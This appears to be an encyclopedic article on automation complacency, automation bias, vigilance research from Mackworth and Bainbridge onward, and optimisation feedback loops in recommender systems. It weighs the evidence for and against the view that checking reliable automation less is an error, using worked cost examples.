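# Automation complacency and optimisation feedback loops in human-AI decision systems

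## Supervising automation, and systems that learn from the choices they shape

Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, so that its failures go unnoticed. An optimisation feedback loop occurs when a system influences people's behaviour, learns from that behaviour and adjusts to it. Research on complacency developed around cockpits and control rooms, while research on feedback loops has centred on recommender systems, which select the songs, videos or products a person sees. The two subjects overlap wherever people and machines make decisions together, because a person may stop checking the machine's output carefully while the machine continues to learn from that person's decisions.

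### The supervisor's task

Someone who supervises automation watches what the system does, judges whether it is right, and intervenes when it is not. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies volume on workload, describes the change from doing a job to overseeing it as a shift from active to supervisory control. Its examples of work that depends on sustained watching include air traffic control, nuclear power, long-distance driving and monitoring patients' vital signs.

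How hard automation is to supervise depends on whether it acts or only advises. An autopilot moves the controls whether or not the pilot is paying attention, so the pilot has to notice a fault and take over in time. Taking over after a period of only watching is itself difficult, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. When software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, nothing happens until the radiologist writes a report. The radiologist therefore has time to examine the image, though the software's marks may already be on the screen.

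An AI agent does the work itself but may stop to ask permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, originally asked its users by default to approve each action. Supervisors then have to judge a long stream of small requests, nearly all harmless, and the resulting decline in attention is called approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. The figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests deserve approval, but Anthropic took it as a sign of reflexive clicking. In August 2026 the company began replacing the prompts on its individual and team plans with an automated check.

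### Complacency, bias and trust

A radiologist who reads chest X-rays with an AI that outlines suspected abnormalities might study every film in full during the first weeks. After months in which the outlines prove accurate, the radiologist might only glance at unmarked films. This is complacency only if the AI's error rate and the danger to patients justify a longer look. Judging whether the radiologist is complacent therefore requires knowing how often the AI fails and how much harm a failure could do.

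Automation bias occurs when the radiologist uses the AI's suggestion, or the absence of one, as a substitute for weighing the evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who defined this bias as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Passing a film as normal after the AI leaves a collapsed lung unmarked is an omission error. Sending a patient for a biopsy after the AI outlines a harmless shadow is a commission error.

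*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both kinds of error in an experiment with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Correct warnings cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition without it, presumably because they took the lack of a warning to mean the prescription was safe.

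The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Because the suggestions didn't come from a real AI and the error rate was high, these results measure how far radiologists will follow advice they believe comes from a machine, and can't be used to estimate how often errors occur in clinics.

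Complacency and automation bias are hard to separate in practice. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treat them as overlapping results of where people direct their attention. In their account, complacency appears when other tasks compete for that attention, as in the laboratory experiments of the 1990s.

Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring correct output. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See distinguish these behaviours from trust, which they define as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A radiologist, for example, may distrust an AI but still follow it at the end of a long shift, or trust it but not have time to open it. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. If an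 AI is excellent on fractures but poor on collapsed lungs, a single level of trust would be wrong for both. Too little trust can also do harm, as in the paper mills Lee and See cite, where operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined much of their benefit.

### Why rare errors slip through

Suppose the AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 5 of them wrong, and the radiologist catches 60% of its errors. The radiologist corrects three scans and accepts the other 997, two of which are wrong. At 50 scans a day, this takes 20 working days, with about one correction every seven working days. Nothing marks the two misses, and accepting them felt the same as accepting the 995 correct readings. A colleague who rechecks 100 of the 997 accepted scans has about an 80% chance of finding neither miss.

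The radiologist also forms an opinion of the AI from the errors that come to light, and that opinion depends on how hard the radiologist looks:

| Share of AI errors caught | Errors caught | Errors missed | AI's accuracy as the radiologist sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 0 | 99.5% |
| 60% | 3 | 2 | 99.7% |
| 20% | 1 | 4 | 99.9% |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 100% |

When the radiologist checks the AI less, they catch fewer of its errors, so it looks more accurate. Experience on the job will not correct this impression unless somebody later reports what happened to the patients.

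Real samples show the same pattern. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes an emergency department where 4 of 346 chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung. The AI missed one of the four, a quarter of the cases, yet it was right 99.7% of the time when it reported no collapsed lung.

*The message matters*, a study of computer-aided cancer detection, also reviews laboratory work showing that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. The effect holds for expert mammographers too.

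Even a radiologist who weighed the evidence perfectly would be slow to overrule this AI. The odds that any given reading is right are 995 to 5, or 199 to 1. If a needless overruling does as much harm as a missed error, the radiologist should overrule only when the film is at least 199 times more likely to look as it does if the AI's reading is wrong than if it is right. If a missed error does 100 times as much harm, the threshold drops to about 2, so the right amount of suspicion depends heavily on how harmful each mistake is.

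### Mackworth's clock

The systematic study of watching for rare events began in the Second World War. British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines, and even trained, motivated observers missed more blips as a flight went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory at the Royal Air Force's request.

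Shalev describes the apparatus in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved round a blank white face one step a second, and volunteers had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. About one movement in a hundred was therefore a target, twice the rate of AI errors in the example above. Volunteers watched for one hour, two hours, or two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

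Detections fell after the first half-hour and stayed low, and the break restored them completely. Shalev calls the fall drastic, while *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at about 10% over the first half-hour, with a slower decline afterwards. A telephone message after an hour, encouraging volunteers to try harder, sharply improved detection, but warning them beforehand to be on high alert at a certain point had no effect. Telling people how well they were doing could also reduce or eliminate the decline, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research in the 75 years since, but the radiologist working with the AI ordinarily gets no such feedback.

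Psychologists still disagree about what declines. The watcher may become worse at telling a skip from a normal step (a loss of sensitivity), or may demand stronger evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that many studies point to the criterion, perhaps because watchers form a more rational estimate of how rare the signals are. If so, part of the decline is a sensible adjustment. *The vigilance decrement* also gives serious consideration to the possibility that people look away or daydream for a while. This is difficult to separate from the other two explanations in the data, since someone who is not looking reports fewer skips, both real and imagined.

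Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer with no automation to trust, so their performance declined because of the watching itself. A person who supervises a machine has the same difficulty, and the machine's good record gives them another reason to look elsewhere.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) applied Mackworth's finding to industrial control rooms. She observed that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable and automate what they can. The operator keeps the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the automatic system and call for help or take over when it fails.

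An operator who takes over from automation needs more skill than usual, because something is probably wrong with the process by then. Yet manual skills fade without use, and people struggle to recall knowledge they rarely need. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Under manual control, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. An operator who must respond to a failure immediately doesn't have time to do this.

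Bainbridge concluded from vigilance studies that nobody can watch effectively for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour. An alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone must notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled. Bainbridge's deepest objection is that operators cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it was installed to decide faster and use more information than they can. She called this "an impossible task" because operators can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, and they have little basis for doing so where weak human judgement was the reason for automating.

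She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. She also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

The paper argues from other people's experiments and from knowledge of industrial plants, and "impossible" is a stronger word than the vigilance data support. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces performance curves from three laboratories in which watchers caught roughly 67% to 85% of the targets at first and still caught over half after 80 minutes or more. The 60% in the scan example is within that range. People can keep catching many rare signals for a long time, but a plant or hospital that relies on the supervisor as its last safeguard needs nearly all of them caught.

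### How a system learns from the choices it shapes

The radiologist's AI, as described so far, doesn't change in response to what the radiologist does, but many other systems do change in response to their users. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in recommenders in which users' choices supply the training data and the trained system then influences the next choices. A music service goes through this cycle in four steps.

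1. Show. The service puts 20 songs in front of a listener who likes jazz and folk equally. By chance, 12 are jazz and 8 are folk.
2. Choose. The listener plays half of each, six jazz songs and four folk songs.
3. Record. The service logs ten plays, 60% of them jazz.
4. Retrain. The service updates its model on the log, estimates that this listener prefers jazz, and picks the next 20 songs accordingly.

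The log mixes the listener's taste with the service's own earlier selection, and a model that ignores what the service offered cannot separate the two. The log also has no data on the millions of songs that the service never offered. With such selective feedback, outcome data exist only for the options that somebody chose, so errors about the rest stay hidden, much as the radiologist's missed scans do. Over many rounds the listener may also come to like jazz more because the service plays it, a change in what people want that is called an induced preference shift.

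Librarians, friends and television advertisements have long steered people's choices. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that recommenders differ because they are more pervasive and persuasive, keep detailed records, and are retrained quickly, often with little human oversight, all of which adds complexity. These differences don't determine whether choices become more or less diverse. Individual diversity (how varied one person's listening is) can rise while collective diversity (how much people's listening differs) falls, if a music service introduces everyone to the same new artists.

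### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether checking a reliable machine less often is an error or a sensible use of scarce attention. Those who take the second view worry more about people who reject good advice. It is also unsettled whether feedback loops narrow choice in practice. Formal models show how they could, but as Pedreschi and colleagues point out, platforms rarely release their data, and the available records typically omit what users saw before they chose and how often the platform retrained its model. Nor is it clear how much complacency and feedback loops reinforce each other. If a hospital retrained its AI on signed reports, the two errors that the radiologist missed would enter the training data as correct answers, but it is not known how often this happens or how much harm it does. Proposed remedies include cognitive forcing (designs that make people think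 before they accept advice, for instance by recording their own answer first), random variation in what a recommender shows, and handing routine checks to another machine. Researchers do not agree on which of these works for which problem.

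## The view that reliable automation makes people stop looking

The psychologists who built the case for complacency, chiefly Raja Parasuraman, Dietrich Manzey, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, describe it as a failure of attention. People have limited attention, and when a machine seems to be working well they have little reason to watch it, so they turn to other tasks without necessarily deciding to neglect it. In the experiments, people missed the automation's failures even though they knew it made mistakes and did the same job well without it. If these researchers are right, telling supervisors to be more careful will do little good, because ordinary carelessness isn't the cause.

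### Watching gauges while flying

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered with a joystick to keep a target centred and moved fuel between tanks with pumps that sometimes cut out, while an automated routine monitored four temperature and pressure meters for them. An earlier report on 24 adults, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes the procedure in detail.

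A pointer on one of the meters drifted away from its normal position sixteen times in every ten minutes. Usually the routine detected the drift, a red light came on, and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the routine failed, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. After that, the program corrected the fault anyway.

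For one group, the routine's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults for half of these participants and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For the other group, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Both groups therefore had an average of 4.5 failures to catch every ten minutes, and differed only in whether the routine's performance varied. The researchers expected constant reliability to be worse because the psychologist Ellen Langer had argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and that habit then hardens this view.

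Participants with the variable routine soon caught more than 80% of its failures. Detection in the constant group stayed low, and the 1993 paper reports a substantial gap between the groups after about 20 minutes. Both groups had detected faults at similarly high rates when they watched the meters without automation, so a difference in skill doesn't explain the gap. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off. The constant group improved but never matched the variable group.

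When monitoring the meters was the only task, participants caught the failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. This is the best evidence that the problem is attention, since participants could see the pointers but missed the failures when they had something else to do. It also distinguishes the effect from the decline that Mackworth found, because his volunteers had nothing to do but watch.

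Half of the constant group supervised a routine that missed seven faults every ten minutes, and they were no better or worse at catching those faults than people whose routine missed two. A sample of 24 people is too small to rule out a modest difference, but the routine's consistency seems to have mattered more than how reliable it was. The researchers had also told participants to focus on steering and fuel while still supervising the routine, so some of the neglect came from following instructions. The constant group missed more failures than the variable group and steered and managed fuel no better, although critics argue that low monitoring can still be the optimal choice.

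A companion experiment in the 1992 report shows that people use the attention that automation frees. When the researchers automated steering or fuel management, participants monitored the meters more accurately, although practice reduced this benefit. Participants were poor at noticing small irregularities in the automated task. Afterwards, they reported 50% of the irregularities in steering, 40% in monitoring and 25% in fuel management.

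### The same events with and without an aid

The flight-simulation experiments compared one kind of automation with another, but Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, in work published in 1999, compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. In *Automation*, the final report to NASA on this research, Skitka describes how 80 students flew eight short simulated flights containing 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, that called for a button press. For half of the students, an automated monitor announced the events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The researchers had told these students that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

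| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Omission errors on the 6 unannounced events | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Commission errors on the 6 wrong instructions | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, each student gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it failed, so students with the aid did better overall. That advantage would have disappeared if each of the 12 events had mattered about twice as much as an ordinary one, and in a real cockpit the rare event that the automation gets wrong could easily matter far more than that. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) drew an alarming lesson for cockpit design from the missed events. The lesson is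 reasonable as a warning, but it extrapolates far from students playing a simplified simulation.

Lenient scoring probably also lowered the 3% figure for the students who had no aid. Skitka counted any button press, right or wrong, as noticing one of the six unannounced events, and these students got 18% of the ordinary events wrong. But the same rule applied to both groups, and the gap between 3% and 41% is too large for scoring to explain.

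The students underrated the aid, estimating that it caught 81% of events when it caught 94%, yet they still missed two-fifths of the events that it missed. This is hard to explain if complacency is simply too much trust. Students who said the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. They answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their performance to themselves.

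A follow-up tested whether a second person would help by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring and also had multiplication problems to do. Averaged over all conditions, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each. In the published version of the study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that pairs and individuals were equally prone to both. An on-screen prompt to verify each instruction made no difference either. Explaining automation bias to participants beforehand cut commission errors to 2.59, from 3.84 with ordinary training, but did not change omission errors. This makes sense if attention is the problem, because a forewarned person can be suspicious of a wrong instruction but has nothing to prompt a check when the aid misses an event.

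Trained pilots have made similar mistakes. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, recount a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of the pilots complied, although cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, a quarter made the same error.

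### How attention drifts away

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey turned findings like these into a model. The model starts with what they call complacency potential, a readiness to leave automation unwatched. This readiness is greater in people who are disposed to trust machines, and it increases when a system is reliable, behaves consistently and does more of the work.

Complacency potential leads to neglect only when other tasks compete for a person's attention, or when the person is tired or poorly motivated. A radiologist who thinks highly of an AI may still study every film on a quiet afternoon, but on a busy one looks at the films less often or less thoroughly, and so knows less about what is in them.

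Looking away usually does no harm, because the automation is working. The radiologist gets through more cases without incident, which makes them more likely to look away again. A failure has the opposite effect, but only if the person finds out about it. With the AI that misreads 5 scans in every 1,000, a radiologist who handles 50 scans a day and catches every error still makes no corrections on about 78% of days. One who catches a fifth of the errors makes none on about 95% of days, and so has even less reason to look harder.

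The flight simulator had the same property. A fault that nobody caught disappeared after ten seconds while the green light stayed on. Someone whose routine failed seven times in ten minutes could therefore have noticed nothing wrong. That may be why even a very unreliable routine produced complacency, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

Parasuraman and Manzey also argue that a person can look straight at the contrary evidence and not take it in, just as people concentrating on one object can fail to notice another in plain view. A radiologist who is thinking about the next patient may look at a collapsed lung without noticing it, particularly if the absence of an outline has led them to expect a normal film. An eye-tracker would record that as a check, as would hospital software that logs whether the radiologist opened the image, so such logs are weak proof of supervision.

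It is less clear why people sometimes look at the evidence and still follow bad advice. They may not process what they see, or they may give it too little weight. Jovchevski and colleagues note that Parasuraman found little evidence to decide between these explanations.

The model organises results well but can't predict them precisely, since it gives no figure for how much neglect a given number of uneventful hours produces. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* makes a similar complaint about the field. It describes the conditions that produce complacency as well understood from experiments, along with remedies such as periodically returning control to the operator, but says that strong psychological theory has been missing. The paper presents a computer simulation of human performance intended to supply some.

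Behaviour on the road is also less uniform than one might expect from the model. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road markedly more when the automation was on, but that the research as a whole was mixed on this and on whether automation changes drivers' mental workload.

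### More automation and worse failures

If people pay less attention to whatever a machine handles, automating more of a job should make normal work go better and failures go worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall. For example, medical software might only display a patient's symptoms, or it might also offer a diagnosis, recommend a treatment and operate the infusion pump. Each added step should help while the software works but leave the doctor less able to cope when it stops.

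Onnasch and colleagues tested this in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment twice, by how much the machine did and by how well people performed. They then measured how closely the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which runs from +1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones.

For routine performance, tau averaged +0.51 across 16 experiments. Ignoring ties, people did better with more automation in about three comparisons out of four. For performance after the automation broke down, tau was −0.34 across nine experiments, so people did worse with more automation in roughly two comparisons out of three. People's awareness of what was going on also tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29, across 11 experiments).

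The trade-off looked much steeper when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that included this change, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The −0.90 is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown.

Ranks also show how consistently people did worse, but not how much worse. Onnasch and colleagues gave two conditions different ranks whenever the difference between them was statistically significant, so a tiny loss and a disastrous one could count the same. The 2014 analysis therefore supports the claim that more automation makes failures harder to handle, but the designer of an infusion pump can't use it to estimate how much harder. It also found no sign that the number of competing tasks made a difference.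 That fits poorly with a theory based on divided attention, though only four of the experiments used a single task.

Later critics questioned whether such results carry over to real workplaces. The engineer David Kaber worried that individual experiments on levels of automation showed inconsistent trends. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to Kaber, considered the selection of the 18 studies reasonable but doubted that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a complex system. They argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from the parts. They preferred to study complex workplaces directly and draw design principles from the findings. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended the trade-off model and argued that simplifying it in some places and elaborating it in others could answer some of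 Kaber's concerns. Designers can reasonably expect the trade-off, but if they need to know its size, they will have to measure it in the system they are working on.

### Failing to look, and looking but deferring

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows a machine's advice, or its silence, without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person attends to that evidence and follows the machine anyway. For example, someone who signs an AI's report without opening the X-ray shows weak automation bias, while someone who sees a collapsed lung that the report missed and still signs it shows strong automation bias. Both may cause the same harm, but Jovchevski and colleagues argue that they have gone wrong in different ways.

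Jovchevski and colleagues treat the weak form as close to complacency. The person is blamed for negligence because they ought to have checked, given their role and what was at stake. That blame is justified only if they could reasonably have recognised the contrary evidence with the expertise the job calls for. A supervisor whose employer allows a few seconds per case does not have that opportunity, and Jovchevski and colleagues do not count errors made under an unreasonable workload as automation bias. Responsibility for those errors seems to lie with whoever set the workload.

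The strong form involves what they call epistemic deference, which means treating a judgement as more credible than one's own because of where it comes from. They argue that someone who defers in this way wrongly gives up acting on their own judgement and fails in a duty to exercise it where the stakes are high. This isn't inattention, because the person did look. They accept that deference may be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on something that people can't verify. They also set aside deference that comes from institutions. In a survey they cite, Canadian judges and lawyers preferred to use risk-assessment software that many of them did not think especially reliable, because it lowered the professional risk of deciding for themselves.

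One objection is that many cases of strong bias are just people sensibly doubting themselves. A pathologist who is unsure of an estimate and knows the AI has a good record has reason to switch to the AI's estimate. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that how confident a person feels has no bearing on whether their trust in the system is calibrated. They give the example of a loan officer who hesitantly judges an applicant creditworthy, then follows an AI's high-risk label despite knowing its data underrepresent gig workers like the applicant. Low confidence does not excuse the officer, who had a specific reason to discount the label.

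The reply works for the loan officer but is less convincing for their main experimental example. In a 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates of tumour-cell content with an AI's help. In 67 cases they abandoned their own independent estimate for the AI's, which made 29 answers better and 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as strong automation bias. But even a good adviser is sometimes wrong, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that following the advice was a mistake. Switching should be judged by its overall effect, and a split of 38 to 29 could easily arise by chance if switching were as likely to improve an answer as to worsen it.

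The other experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) is more persuasive. People played a game in which they decided whether to cooperate with a partner after studying the partner's record. Among players who had judged that the partner was very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% cooperated when they were encouraged to by advice labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. The AI label led many of these players to act against their own clear judgement.

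### Whether too much trust explains it

The distinction between weak and strong bias reflects an older disagreement about causes. Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both complacency and automation bias to overtrust in the automation. Skitka and Mosier put more weight on saving effort. In their account, people use the machine's output as a shortcut because checking is work, whatever they think of the machine. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's group found that people who believed computers make better decisions made more commission errors, but considered the relationship fairly weak. The relationship was stronger in earlier work where all the relevant information was easy to see, and effort mattered more when information was harder to get.

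Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants, published between January 2015 and April 2025. Trust repeatedly emerged as a major influence on overreliance. In the study by Küper and colleagues, it accounted for up to 24.1% of the variation in how much people relied on the AI, a substantial share for one psychological factor. Romeo and Conti conclude, however, that trust does not fully account for automation bias.

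Some of the studies reviewed found that people's trust in automation did not match their reliance on it. In one experiment, radiologists rated advice lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but relied on it anyway. In another, Sato and colleagues gave people a warning system that was right 70% of the time. Participants in the high-risk condition trusted it more, whatever its actual reliability, but still divided their attention well enough to monitor it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that overtrust leads directly to neglect.

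Mental effort seems to explain part of what trust does not. An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which Romeo and Conti discuss, found automation bias even among people with only one task, and linked it to how hard the machine's output was to verify. Participants with a single task did well in the 1993 study because catching a stray pointer is easy for someone with nothing else to do. Verifying a prescription or a tumour count demands so much attention by itself that people may skimp on it even without a second task.

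Other results don't fit either explanation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) studied decisions about whether to renew teachers' contracts, and found that participants followed an algorithm's low score more readily when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than when the name sounded Dutch. Neither general trust in machines nor a wish to save effort would produce that difference, since the algorithm and the work were the same in both cases. Participants seem to have accepted the advice when it agreed with what they already believed. Two more studies in the review, by Selten and colleagues and by Bashkirova and Krpan, also found no evidence of automation bias and pointed to confirmation bias instead.

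The review is a better test of overtrust than of complacency. Its most common measure of automation bias was agreement with an incorrect AI recommendation, which records what people decided but not where they looked. Someone who never checked, someone who checked but missed the error, and someone who saw the error but deferred would all get the same score. Romeo and Conti also treat complacency and automation bias as interchangeable, for simplicity. To find out how often people stop looking, researchers would have to record which evidence each person consulted and what they made of it before the AI's answer appeared.

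## The view that checking less is often reasonable and distrust costs more

Watching a reliable machine less is not necessarily a mistake. In *Attention and complacency* (2000), the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that showing a supervisor is complacent requires first working out how often someone in that job should look. Someone with several things to watch can't look at them all at once and will miss some failures even if they divide their attention perfectly. Most experiments on complacency count these misses without specifying the best rate of looking.

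A pilot who glances at the gauges every 20 seconds will miss about half of the faults that last ten seconds, but may still be right to spend the rest of the time keeping the aircraft level. Moray and Inagaki also thought that calling people "complacent" blamed the wrong party. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the term's use in safety investigations, quotes their warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

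If checking less is often sensible, overreliance may be a smaller problem than it looks, and underreliance a larger one. People also cause harm when they ignore a correct warning or abandon a useful tool, but accident reports rarely record it.

### The best rate of looking

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency*, Bagheri and Jamieson built the benchmark that Moray and Inagaki had asked for. They used the flight simulator from the 1993 complacency experiment and told participants that steering, managing fuel and supervising the automated gauges mattered equally.

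They assumed that a person can look at only one task at a time and that each look takes a second, so the looks per second at the gauges (x), the steering (y) and the fuel (z) can't add up to more than 1. Each task had a penalty that ran from 1 for someone who never looked at it to 0 for someone who looked every second. They had pilot participants look at one task at fixed intervals, in time with a metronome, to find out how quickly the penalty fell between those extremes. The best strategy minimises the sum of the three penalties.

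That strategy was to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the steering every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. It was almost the same whether the routine caught 87.5% or 56.25% of the faults.

A machine's reliability can still affect how much checking it needs. Bagheri and Jamieson's result follows from how they defined the penalty, which was the share of the routine's failures that a person missed. The better routine failed twice every ten minutes and the worse one seven times, so each missed failure of the better routine counted three and a half times as much. If every missed failure had carried the same penalty, the better routine would have needed fewer checks.

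Bagheri and Jamieson compared the benchmark with eye-tracking data from 24 people. Those whose automated routine was always highly reliable looked at the gauges less than the model's optimum. They also caught fewer failures than any other group, including the one whose routine was consistently poor. In the 1993 experiment, by contrast, the level of reliability had made no difference.

But they didn't get steadily worse, as one would expect if good experience with a machine breeds neglect. After the first half-hour they looked at the gauges more, and by the eighth of the twelve ten-minute blocks they did so about as efficiently as everyone else. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency. That conclusion is too generous, because the group still caught fewer failures after its looking improved. The attention model predicts this pattern if people look at a gauge without taking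 it in. Chance could also explain some of the pattern, since there were so few people in each condition and only two failures per block.

People had little reason to look at the gauges when the routine was reliable. Someone who followed the optimal strategy would look about 140 times in ten minutes to find two failures, or 70 looks per failure, compared with 20 with the poor routine. Bagheri and Jamieson questioned the point of automating the gauges, since a person who looked at the optimal rate could catch nearly every fault without the routine.

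### When a check is worth making

The trade-off is easier to see for a single decision. Let p be the chance that a machine's output is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss if the error gets through, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With a check, some errors still get through, so the expected loss is p × (1 − d) × L, plus the cost c. The check is worth making when

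p × d × L > c.

Suppose a clerk reviews expense claims that software has already approved. A wrongly approved claim loses the company £500, a check finds 80% of the errors, and each check takes £5 of the clerk's time. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, a check is worth 0.02 × 0.8 × £500 = £8, and the clerk should make it. If the software is wrong 0.5% of the time, the same check is worth £2, less than it costs. The break-even error rate is 1.25%.

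| Software's error rate | Errors in 1,000 claims | Total cost with no checks | Total cost with every claim checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | £10,000 | £7,000 |
| 1.25% | 12.5 | £6,250 | £6,250 |
| 0.5% | 5 | £2,500 | £5,500 |

At the lowest error rate, a clerk who checks every claim more than doubles the company's costs. An experimenter who counted only missed errors would still rate this clerk the better supervisor.

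The clerk can do better still by checking selectively. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claims are in foreign currencies and contain four of the five errors. Checking one of these is worth £16, and checking any other claim is worth about 44p. Checking only the foreign claims brings the total cost down to £1,400, so the clerk is right to leave the other 90% unchecked.

By the same arithmetic, the argument for checking less is strong when errors do little harm but weak when they are dangerous, as they can be in radiology. With an AI that is wrong 0.5% of the time, a check is worthwhile if missing an error would be more than 250 times as bad as spending the time to check. If a second look at a film takes two minutes, a missed error would have to be worse than losing a little over eight hours of the radiologist's time, and a missed collapsed lung plainly is.

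Checks can also do harm because people sometimes "correct" output that was right, which the example has so far ignored. More accurate software produces more correct output that a checker could overturn by mistake. Suppose the clerk wrongly rejects one in every hundred valid claims, and each wrong rejection also costs £500 in appeals and ill will. At a 2% error rate, this adds £4.90 to the average cost of a check. The check now costs £9.90 and is still worth only £8, so even the software with the higher error rate is better left unchecked.

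### Where the rule goes wrong

People who check for a living usually bear the effort of checking but seldom the loss from a missed error. If the clerk bears a tenth of the loss from a bad claim, a check at the 2% error rate is worth 80p to the clerk and £8 to the company. Skipping the check is therefore sensible for the clerk, even though it harms everyone else.

An employer can try to close the gap with pay, but this becomes more expensive as the machine improves. If the company pays the clerk only for errors caught, it must pay at least £312.50 per catch at a 2% error rate to make the effort worthwhile, and £1,250 at 0.5%. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a Wharton summary of research on this problem, describes the same pattern, in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, so a rational manager may not pay for oversight even where it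 would give the best results.

The rule also requires the supervisor to know p, which, like the error rate of the radiologist's AI, looks lower the less they check. The clerk would have to check about 240 claims in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the software's error rate is below 1.25%. Even software with an error rate of 0.5% would pass that test only 30% of the time. Some checks are therefore worth making even when they cost more than they save on the claim in hand, because they help the supervisor judge whether it is safe to skip others.

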